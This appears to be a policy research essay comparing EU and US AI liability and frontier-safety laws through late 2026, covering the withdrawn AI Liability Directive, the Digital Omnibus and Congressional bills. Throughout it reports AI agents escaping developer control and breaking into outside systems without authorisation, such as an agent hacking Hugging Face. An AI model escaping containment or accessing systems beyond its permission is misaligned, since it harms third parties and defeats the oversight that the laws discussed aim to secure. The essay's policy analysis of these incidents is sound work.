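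Euronews reported in October that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents involving their AI systems (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). OpenAI's agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations without authorisation. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

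The investigation may fail because of the Act's exemption for research, which lawyers argue puts the testing of models outside the Commission's authority. The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to assess risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have little power over a model that escapes before its release.

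The AI Office is also short of people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Fines could take some time. The Commission's first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, produced none in their first year.

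### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* (2022) to help people who have a good claim but can't prove it. The proposal explained that AI systems are often too complex and opaque for victims to show what went wrong, so they may give up before suing. The directive would have applied to fault-based claims, which broadly correspond to negligence claims in the United States. It would have changed how claimants could prove their case, but kept each country's definitions of fault and damage.

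EUbusiness uses recruitment software to illustrate how the directive would have worked. Suppose an employer's AI tool automatically rejects a 58-year-old nurse's job application. She suspects that the tool gives older applicants low scores because the developer trained it mostly on the records of young staff. She wants compensation for the pay she has lost.

Without the directive, she would usually have to prove that the developer was at fault, that its fault led the tool to reject her, and that the rejection caused her loss. The developer holds most of the evidence for the first two points.

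Under the directive, she would first have asked the developer for its records on the training data. If it refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, even before filing her suit. She would have needed to show the court her claim was plausible, perhaps by pointing to equally qualified colleagues of her age whom the tool had also rejected. The court would have limited the order to the evidence she needed and protected trade secrets. If she had then sued and the developer had disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty in question.

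If the records had shown that the training data did not meet the AI Act's quality standards, the nurse would have proved fault. The court would then have presumed that the bad data affected the tool's decision, provided this was reasonably likely. The developer could have rebutted this by showing that the tool rejected her because she lacked a required licence. She would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her loss.

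The proposal had large gaps. The disclosure rule covered only "high-risk" systems, the AI Act's term for systems with sensitive uses such as recruitment. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The preamble also excluded harm from human decisions that AI had only informed, so the nurse might have had no help if a manager had read her score and rejected her himself. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises this exclusion because people often rely heavily on AI recommendations, though it suggests courts could have interpreted it narrowly.

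Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for some AI systems. In the Commission's public consultation, which received 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate. The Commission left strict liability out of its proposal and planned to reconsider it five years after the deadline for countries to adopt the directive. The proposal would have helped claimants more than California's AB 316, which only removes one defence, but it was far less demanding than the strict liability bills that failed in the American states.

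### The withdrawal

Two years after the proposal, member states were still disputing its basic provisions. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024) records that most of their concerns about the presumption of causation were about complicated text and unclear concepts. Some comments suggested that the AI Act's database would be enough to identify whom to sue. The member state then holding the Council's presidency offered a much shorter draft, which removed several conditions for the presumption, including the requirement that the fault was reasonably likely to have affected the AI's output. These cuts would have made the rule simpler but also easier for claimants to use, so they were unlikely to win over businesses.

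In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposed liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Virkkunen added that member states would have applied the directive differently. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal in July, after some member states and members of Parliament had tried to save the proposal (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*).

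Some suspected that the Commission withdrew the directive under American pressure. US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris just before the announcement and had met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in Parliament, asked the Commission for documents that might show whether the suspicion was right, and sued when it did not provide them. Verfassungsblog accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision but points out that the proposal was already in trouble. The Council's paper supports this, since it dates from more than three months before the summit.

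Technology companies had been pushing for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Industry representatives quoted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* said the withdrawal could "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation". The think tank cep had objected to forced disclosure on legal grounds in *AI Liability*, arguing that it would intrude on the sovereignty of the many member states with no such rule and that it was unfair because courts could impose it only on defendants.

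Civil society organisations wrote an open letter in favour of strong liability rules. Axel Voss, the conservative German who led Parliament's work on the directive, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", according to the law firm Wiggin. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* recounts that Voss had earlier worried that the proposal overlapped with the new product liability rules, but thought those rules had enough loopholes to justify a second law. Some members of Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee called the proposal "unnecessary and premature", but the committee voted to continue work on AI liability.

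### The product liability law that passed

In 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive to replace the one from 1985. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one. Liability under the directive is strict, so people injured by defective AI do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can also order a defendant to disclose evidence under certain conditions, so part of what the Commission wanted from the AI Liability Directive did become law. The withdrawn proposal would also have let people obtain evidence before they sued.

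The directive covers personal injury, property damage and loss of data. It leaves out purely financial loss, violations of personality rights such as privacy and dignity, and damage to property used commercially. It lets manufacturers avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

If the hospital's agent had corrupted its patient records in Europe, the patient could claim for her allergic reaction, but the hospital could not claim for its cancelled operations or its professional files. The nurse could not recover her lost pay. In the electricity grid example, the owner could not use the directive to recover any of the $2 billion, because all the destroyed equipment was commercial property. People physically injured as a result of the attack could claim, but the developer might reply that nobody could have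 discovered the defect.

Victims whom product liability doesn't cover can still sue under national law, usually by proving fault. The AI Liability Directive would have covered any type of damage and any type of victim, so its withdrawal matters most for losses that product liability excludes.

### Delays to the AI Act

The political mood that helped end the liability directive has also affected the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation to simplify the Act. Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Its publication on 24 July ended the legislative process, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the regulation took effect three days later. A separate proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity was still before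 legislators in July, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Omnibus postponed most duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. So even if the liability directive had become law, the nurse could not yet use the AI Act's standards for training data to prove that the developer was at fault.

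The Omnibus delayed many of the Act's ex-ante rules for ordinary AI systems but kept those for frontier models (general-purpose models with systemic risk) on schedule. Some of its changes are stricter than the original Act. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

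### Why safety rules came first in Europe

The Commission's control over proposals partly explains the different outcomes. Parliament can ask for a law, as it did with strict liability in 2020, but cannot introduce one itself. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal before the other institutions have adopted it, a veto with no close American equivalent. Parliament or the Council could have challenged the withdrawal in court, though a Verfassungsblog article predicted that the Commission would win if it gave adequate reasons. The AI Act was already law when a new Commission took office in December 2024 with simplification as a priority, but the liability directive was still a proposal and could be withdrawn.

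But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the Commission proposed the revised Product Liability Directive together with the AI Liability Directive, and only the Product Liability Directive became law. The more important difference was probably how much each proposal intruded on national law. The EU had regulated liability for defective products since 1985, so the revised directive updated a system that member states had already accepted. The AI Act also built on long-standing EU product-safety law, which sets common requirements so that companies can sell the same product in every member state.

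Fault-based liability, by contrast, is mostly governed by national law. The Commission warned in its proposal that "long-standing legal traditions" made member states reluctant to coordinate reforms of private law. It tried to reduce the conflict by changing only how claimants prove their case. Businesses would still have needed experts on each country's liability law, as Verfassungsblog points out, so they would have gained little of the legal certainty the Commission had promised them.

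Europe also has fewer powerful lawyers who profit from injury suits and lobby to make them easier to bring. Most member states told the Council that the losing side typically pays the legal costs, which makes suing riskier than in the United States, where each side usually pays its own lawyers. Consumer Attorneys of California supported AB 316, while the directive's most visible supporters were consumer groups, academics and civil society organisations. Having fewer such lawyers may have weakened the campaign for the liability directive, but the revised Product Liability Directive passed despite the same disadvantage.

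## Liability and safety bills in the United States Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a liability law nor a safety law for frontier AI developers. Its members had proposed strict liability, a liability shield, third-party audits, a power to block releases, and full licensing.

This is weak evidence about the common claim, because few AI bills get through Congress. A bill usually needs a committee's approval, a majority in the House, 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and the president's signature. The federal bills are more useful for comparing what sponsors wanted and what they would trade for it.

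| Proposal | Kind of rule | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Liability shield | Lummis (R) | Introduced June 2025, not passed |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability, partly strict | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Ex-ante, with pre-emption | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Draft of June 2026; its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
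| FRONTIER Act | Ex-ante; first version had pre-emption | Obernolte and Trahan, then Trahan | Introduced July 2026, since revised, not passed |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Introduced by 1 October 2026, not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Liability to third parties | Trahan (D) | Draft of October 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Ex-ante, with pre-emption | None named | Leaked October 2026; company promised changes |
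| MONITOR Act | Licensing | Schiff (D) | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluation and liability | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Draft of December 2026 |

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin of Illinois and Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill would treat every AI system as a product. Its text would allow an injured individual, a class of individuals, a state attorney general or the US Attorney General to sue a developer in federal court for physical, financial, reputational or emotional harm, or for damage to property.

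The claimant would have to prove that the harm resulted from one of four things:

- the developer designed the system carelessly, when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk
- the developer gave inadequate warnings about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen
- the system did not live up to an express promise the developer had made about it
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it

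The last of these is strict liability, so the developer would have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care".

The hospital patient with the corrupted medication record would have a better case under this bill than under existing law. She could challenge the software's design without first arguing that software is a product. If she could not identify the fault, a court could infer a defect from the accident, provided that defects ordinarily cause such accidents. If the developer was insolvent, she could sue the hospital instead.

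The hospital itself might have no claim under the bill. The clause on who may sue lists only officials and individuals, although one of the bill's headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The company that owned the electricity grid in the earlier example would have the same problem, and both would have to rely on state law.

It is also unclear whether strict liability claims would require proof of a reasonable alternative design. The bill requires that proof for negligent design claims, but its strict liability provision does not mention it. If courts did not require it there, developers could owe compensation for accidents that no known design would have prevented. If courts did require it, the provision would add much less to the negligence claim.

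A federal safety law would make the AI LEAD Act more powerful. Under the bill, a system that violated a safety statute or regulation would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce, while a developer that had complied could still be held liable. The bill would also let states pass stronger protections.

National Law Review reports that some critics expect the bill to stifle innovation and others find its standards too vague. It adds that defects "at the time of sale" are hard to identify in systems that keep learning, and that the bill would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment. The focus on the time of sale would also fail to close a gap in existing product liability law, under which someone harmed by a model that escaped during testing might have no claim for defective design.

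### Hacking by AI agents

After several developers' AI agents broke into outside systems, two proposals in October 2026 addressed this kind of accident. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

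The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already lets some victims sue, but it generally requires that a person accessed the computer knowingly or intentionally. When an AI agent breaks in without instructions, there may be no such person. The effect of the Hawley–Murphy bill therefore depends on what state of mind a victim or prosecutor would have to prove. Requiring intent would leave most of these break-ins uncovered, while liability without fault would make developers pay even for break-ins they had tried to prevent.

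Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also reports that it aims to help injured people recover damages from developers.

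A third party here is someone outside the contract between the developer and its customer, such as the hospital's patient or a company whose network an agent enters. Third parties can already sue for negligence, but they face the same obstacles as the patient. They also cannot negotiate better terms in advance or choose a safer supplier, as a customer might.

### Senator Lummis's liability shield

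Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, wanted to reduce developers' liability. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect a developer from civil suits over its product's errors when a doctor, lawyer or other trained professional used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's testing and limitations and the instructions that govern its behaviour, and keep both up to date. Developers that acted recklessly or fraudulently would lose the protection.

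Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for a drug dose, gets one ten times too high, and prescribes it. Under existing law, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice and the developer for negligence. Under the RISE Act, the patient could sue only the doctor, unless she could prove that the developer's conduct was worse than careless.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since doctors are trained to check a dose, carry malpractice insurance, and could learn from the published documents when to be wary. But it is the developer who can repair the model, and the shield would give it less reason to. The shield might not apply in the case of the patient whose records the hospital's agent corrupted, because her doctor relied on the agent's output without using the agent.

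Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. The RISE Act concerns everyday professional mistakes, so it would not affect a claim by the owner of an electricity grid.

### From licensing to audits

Licensing was the first prominent federal proposal for frontier models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. That September Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general models and people harmed by AI could sue. Congress enacted neither the licensing nor the right to sue. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the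 American lead in AI.

The next serious House proposal would require much less. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft borrowed most of its frontier rules, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, from California, New York and Illinois.

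The draft went further than the states on audits. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every six months, and a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would license the auditors. Auditors would check compliance and judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate for catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports a maximum fine of $1 million a day and proposed funding for CAISI of $100 million a year for three years. NetChoice, which had opposed the Illinois audits, supported the draft in general but called its auditing regime "aggressive".

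In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed. It would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for the documents developers publish, which California officials can't do. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in little detail. He also thought Illinois's auditors would compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and that licensing could prevent this.

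But Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's precautions inadequate. CAISI could fine a developer for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. The draft also protected only whistleblowers who reported a violation of federal law, so an employee who disclosed a lawful but dangerous practice would have no federal protection.

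Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The bill cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and required a report whenever a developer lost control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. It also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days, and a developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

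In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, he also wanted to add provisions on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

### How pre-emption became the price

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Its supporters in Congress first sought it without offering federal safety rules in exchange. In 2025 they added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

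President Trump then tried to restrain the states himself. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked officials to draft a national framework for Congress to enact. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to override state laws.

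Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat willing to sponsor pre-emption. According to Bullock, he persuaded Trahan by accepting substantial federal safety rules, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, helped motivate her. For three years, the resulting draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

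The clause's obvious targets were the three state frontier laws. Trahan's office also listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data. Bullock thought courts would probably read the clause as covering more than these laws, and would have supported a version limited to the state laws that the draft replaced. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires changes to a model's training. The draft would override this law if a court classified it as a rule about development, but not if the court classified it as a rule about use.

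The draft exempted laws of general applicability, which should include ordinary negligence law. States would therefore have kept most of their liability rules but lost their ex-ante rules. In California, the owner of the electricity grid could still have sued a careless developer, but the state could no longer have enforced the developer's duty to publish a safety framework.

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules the most that states could require instead of the least, Roll Call reported. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the pre-emption clause to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but the clause still covered the main provisions of all three frontier laws.

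Senators were negotiating a similar exchange. In early September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft combined a "duty of care" for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with pre-emption of state AI laws. Unlike the duty of care in negligence law, this one would have worked as an ex-ante rule. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could have demanded proof, before anyone was hurt, that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

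In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They opposed giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". By early December, the Senate talks had not produced a bipartisan frontier bill.

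### The executive branch acts without Congress

While it was trying to weaken state laws, the Trump administration began to control frontier models itself. Shortly before the Great American AI Act draft, an executive order set up voluntary government testing of new models for hacking abilities. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a "de facto licensing regime" that relied on powers Congress had not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

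The episode gave developers a reason to want a federal statute, even one that restricted them, because a statute could also limit what officials may do. The episode also weakened the argument that federal licensing was politically impossible, since a Republican administration had already done something close to it.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would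 have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

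In the electricity grid example, the developer's tests show that its model can break into industrial control systems. Under the first FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could have suspended the model and defended the decision at a hearing afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would have stayed available until a judge agreed that an attack was imminent, which would be hard to prove before the model had attacked anything.

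Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, but they would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them or the models they tested. Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so Congress would have to act again whenever the federal rules became outdated.

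Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, the company conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research.

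After the June order, Anthropic had good reason to want protection from arbitrary decisions. But the FRONTIER Act provided for an expedited hearing without requiring the government to wait for a court's permission. The company could therefore have asked for due process that still let officials act quickly.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Proposals in Congress became much stricter in the autumn. In September Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

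Senator Adam Schiff of California took a less drastic approach. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argued for placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. His MONITOR Act adds licensing, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would largely put the administration's existing practice into law.

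The SAFE AI Act would have the government test AI models itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the bill in November, and Targeted News Service dates the full discussion draft to 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

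The draft would also let CAISI require a certain level of human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

The same draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If government evaluators had missed the grid model's abilities, or judged the safeguards sufficient, and the model had then attacked without instructions, the grid's owner could have sought its $2 billion from the developer. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer would answer that it had passed the government's tests, which is good evidence of reasonable care. Liability for the unintended action itself would weaken that defence. The provision might not help the owner if a human hacker had directed the attack, because the model would have done what its user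 intended.

The draft combines liability with frontier safety rules, two approaches often presented as alternatives. It could therefore face two sets of opponents, as SB 1047 did in California, and the liability provision could again be among the first cut in negotiations.

Trahan also revised the FRONTIER Act. The new version still relies on outside verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

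Dropping pre-emption removed the safety groups' main objection, but also the provision Obernolte had bargained for. In early December he was still talking to Trahan but had not signed on to the revised bill.

### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends that month will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Durbin, one of the AI LEAD Act's two original sponsors, and Lummis, who wrote the RISE Act, are retiring from the Senate.

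The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who largely decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. In October she set out six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Democrats can therefore get a strong bill through committee much more easily than before.

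Democrats can't enact a bill alone, because they will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate and a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump. Republicans who want uniform national rules could again ask for pre-emption in return for their votes. Democrats have less reason to agree than Trahan did in June, because they now control the agenda and Illinois has since enacted its audit law.

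Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Under the SAFE AI Act, the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other provisions would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those provisions would not apply until July 2028, six months after Illinois's audit requirement begins.

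## Interest-group explanations tested on these laws

Several theories of interest-group politics give no reason to expect liability bills to pass more easily than safety rules. The intuitive reason to expect it is that a safety rule immediately costs a few rich companies money, so they fight it, while a liability rule costs them nothing until somebody sues. Economists and political scientists have studied contests like this since the 1960s, and their theories make different predictions about California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and Congress.

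### Few companies against a large public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a safety rule costs each of five developers $20 million a year and is worth $2 a year to each of 100 million people. The public gains $200 million and the developers lose $100 million, so the rule is a net benefit. If a campaign to defeat it costs $5 million, any one developer would save money by paying for the whole campaign. A member of the public has only $2 at stake, and her donation would not change the result, so she is better off letting others pay to defend the rule. If every member of the public reasons this way, nobody pays to defend the rule and it fails.

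If interest-group theory is right, rules that cost developers a lot should fail, whether they create liability or impose duties before harm, and liability shields should pass. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Hochul's cuts to the RAISE Act fit this prediction. The failure of SB 3444 in Illinois counts against it, because the bill would have helped a few companies at the expense of future victims who did not know they would need to sue. So does the EU's enactment of binding rules with large fines. The evidence from Congress is mixed, since no frontier safety law has passed, but the Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws.

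Olson allowed for exceptions. An organisation that exists for another purpose, such as a labour union, can speak for a large group, as can a single member rich enough to pay alone. Unions and consumer groups supported AB 316, and wealthy donors have funded AI safety campaigns. The developers also did not act as one group, since Anthropic opposed the Illinois shield that OpenAI had asked for.

### Who gains as well as who pays

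In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits, as well as their costs, fall on a few people or on many.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's term | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety frameworks and audits |
| Many | Few | Client politics | The Illinois liability shield |
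| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | A broad right to sue, with trial lawyers and developers on opposite sides |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Safety research paid for from general taxes |

Wilson thought a law with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits could pass if a determined person took it up and used a scandal or public scare to overcome industry opposition, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Scott Wiener in California, Alex Bores in New York and Mary Edly-Allen in Illinois played this role. ChatGPT's sudden success gave EU negotiators a similar opportunity. But Wiener sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so his determination can't explain why the first failed and the second became law. Congress has still passed nothing, despite several committed sponsors and a summer of alarming incidents.

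The theory is more helpful on the Illinois shield, SB 3444. Client politics works best when few people notice it, but newspapers covered the bill. They also covered the federal moratorium, even though its supporters had put it in a budget bill.

### Industries that ask for regulation

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and get it, because the state can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, above all keep out competitors. OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023 looks like an example, since an established developer can afford a licence more easily than a newcomer.

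The laws that passed don't fit the theory that large developers use regulation to protect themselves from small rivals. California, New York and Illinois put most of their duties on the largest developers, and trade groups in California complained that SB 53 exempted small ones.

Developers have been more interested in protection from stricter government. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override the main state frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim points out that the FRONTIER Act would not prevent such suspensions. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic's bill comes closer to Stigler's theory than anything else in the five cases, but it is a draft with no named sponsor.

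Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) is less one-sided. In his model, a politician wants support from both the industry and the public, so neither gets everything. Suppose a legislator can add up to three duties to a bill: a safety framework, incident reporting and audits. They would win her 10, 6 and 4 points of public support, and lose her 2, 5 and 7 points of industry support. She adds the framework and the reporting but leaves out the audits, which would lose her more support than they win. If an accident doubles the public's interest, audits would win her 8 points, so she adds them too. She would also add them if developers dropped most of their opposition.

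Peltzman's model describes the American laws well. Wiener and Hochul removed the duties that developers disliked most, and Illinois kept audits once OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted them. Federal proposals became stricter after AI agents broke into outside systems. However, nearly any compromise fits the model unless somebody measures the support on each side beforehand, and nobody did that for these laws.

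### Veto points

George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy changes less when more actors must agree and when their goals differ more. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier laws. Congress, where most bills need votes from both parties in the Senate, has passed none. Even in states under one party's control, the governor's separate power over bills made a large difference, as it did with Newsom in California and Hochul in New York.

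The EU fits the veto-point theory poorly. The AI Act needed the support of the Commission, a majority in Parliament and a large majority of 27 national governments, yet it is the most demanding of the laws that passed. Veto points also don't explain the choice between liability and safety rules, since a governor can veto either.

### Agencies or courts

The research closest to the common claim is about why legislators sometimes create an agency to enforce a policy and sometimes leave enforcement to the courts. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, surveyed other scholars' explanations. Legislators might think agencies are better at regulating, hold an ideology that favours experts, be unsure how the law will work in future, or want to avoid being hurt politically by regulating directly. Fiorina considered most of these reasons compatible and did not choose between them.

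Legislators could avoid blame by passing a law that requires AI models to be "safe" and leaving an agency to decide what that means. If the agency blocks a popular model, or approves one that causes a disaster, voters may blame the agency. The legislators keep the credit for passing the law and can earn more by helping constituents who complain about the agency. Courts can also be blamed, because under a liability rule a jury decides whether the developer was careless. But legislators can call an agency's head to a hearing or threaten its budget, and they can't do much to a jury. The wish to shift blame should therefore make them favour agencies, whereas the common claim depends on the opposite.

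The EU behaved as this theory predicts. The AI Act states developers' duties broadly and leaves the hard cases to the Commission's AI Office. The American states mostly didn't follow this pattern. California dropped the board that SB 1047 would have set up, New York's new office can't block a model, and all three states let developers set their own risk thresholds. State legislators may have avoided the hard decision by leaving it to the companies, which is easier than leaving it to an agency.

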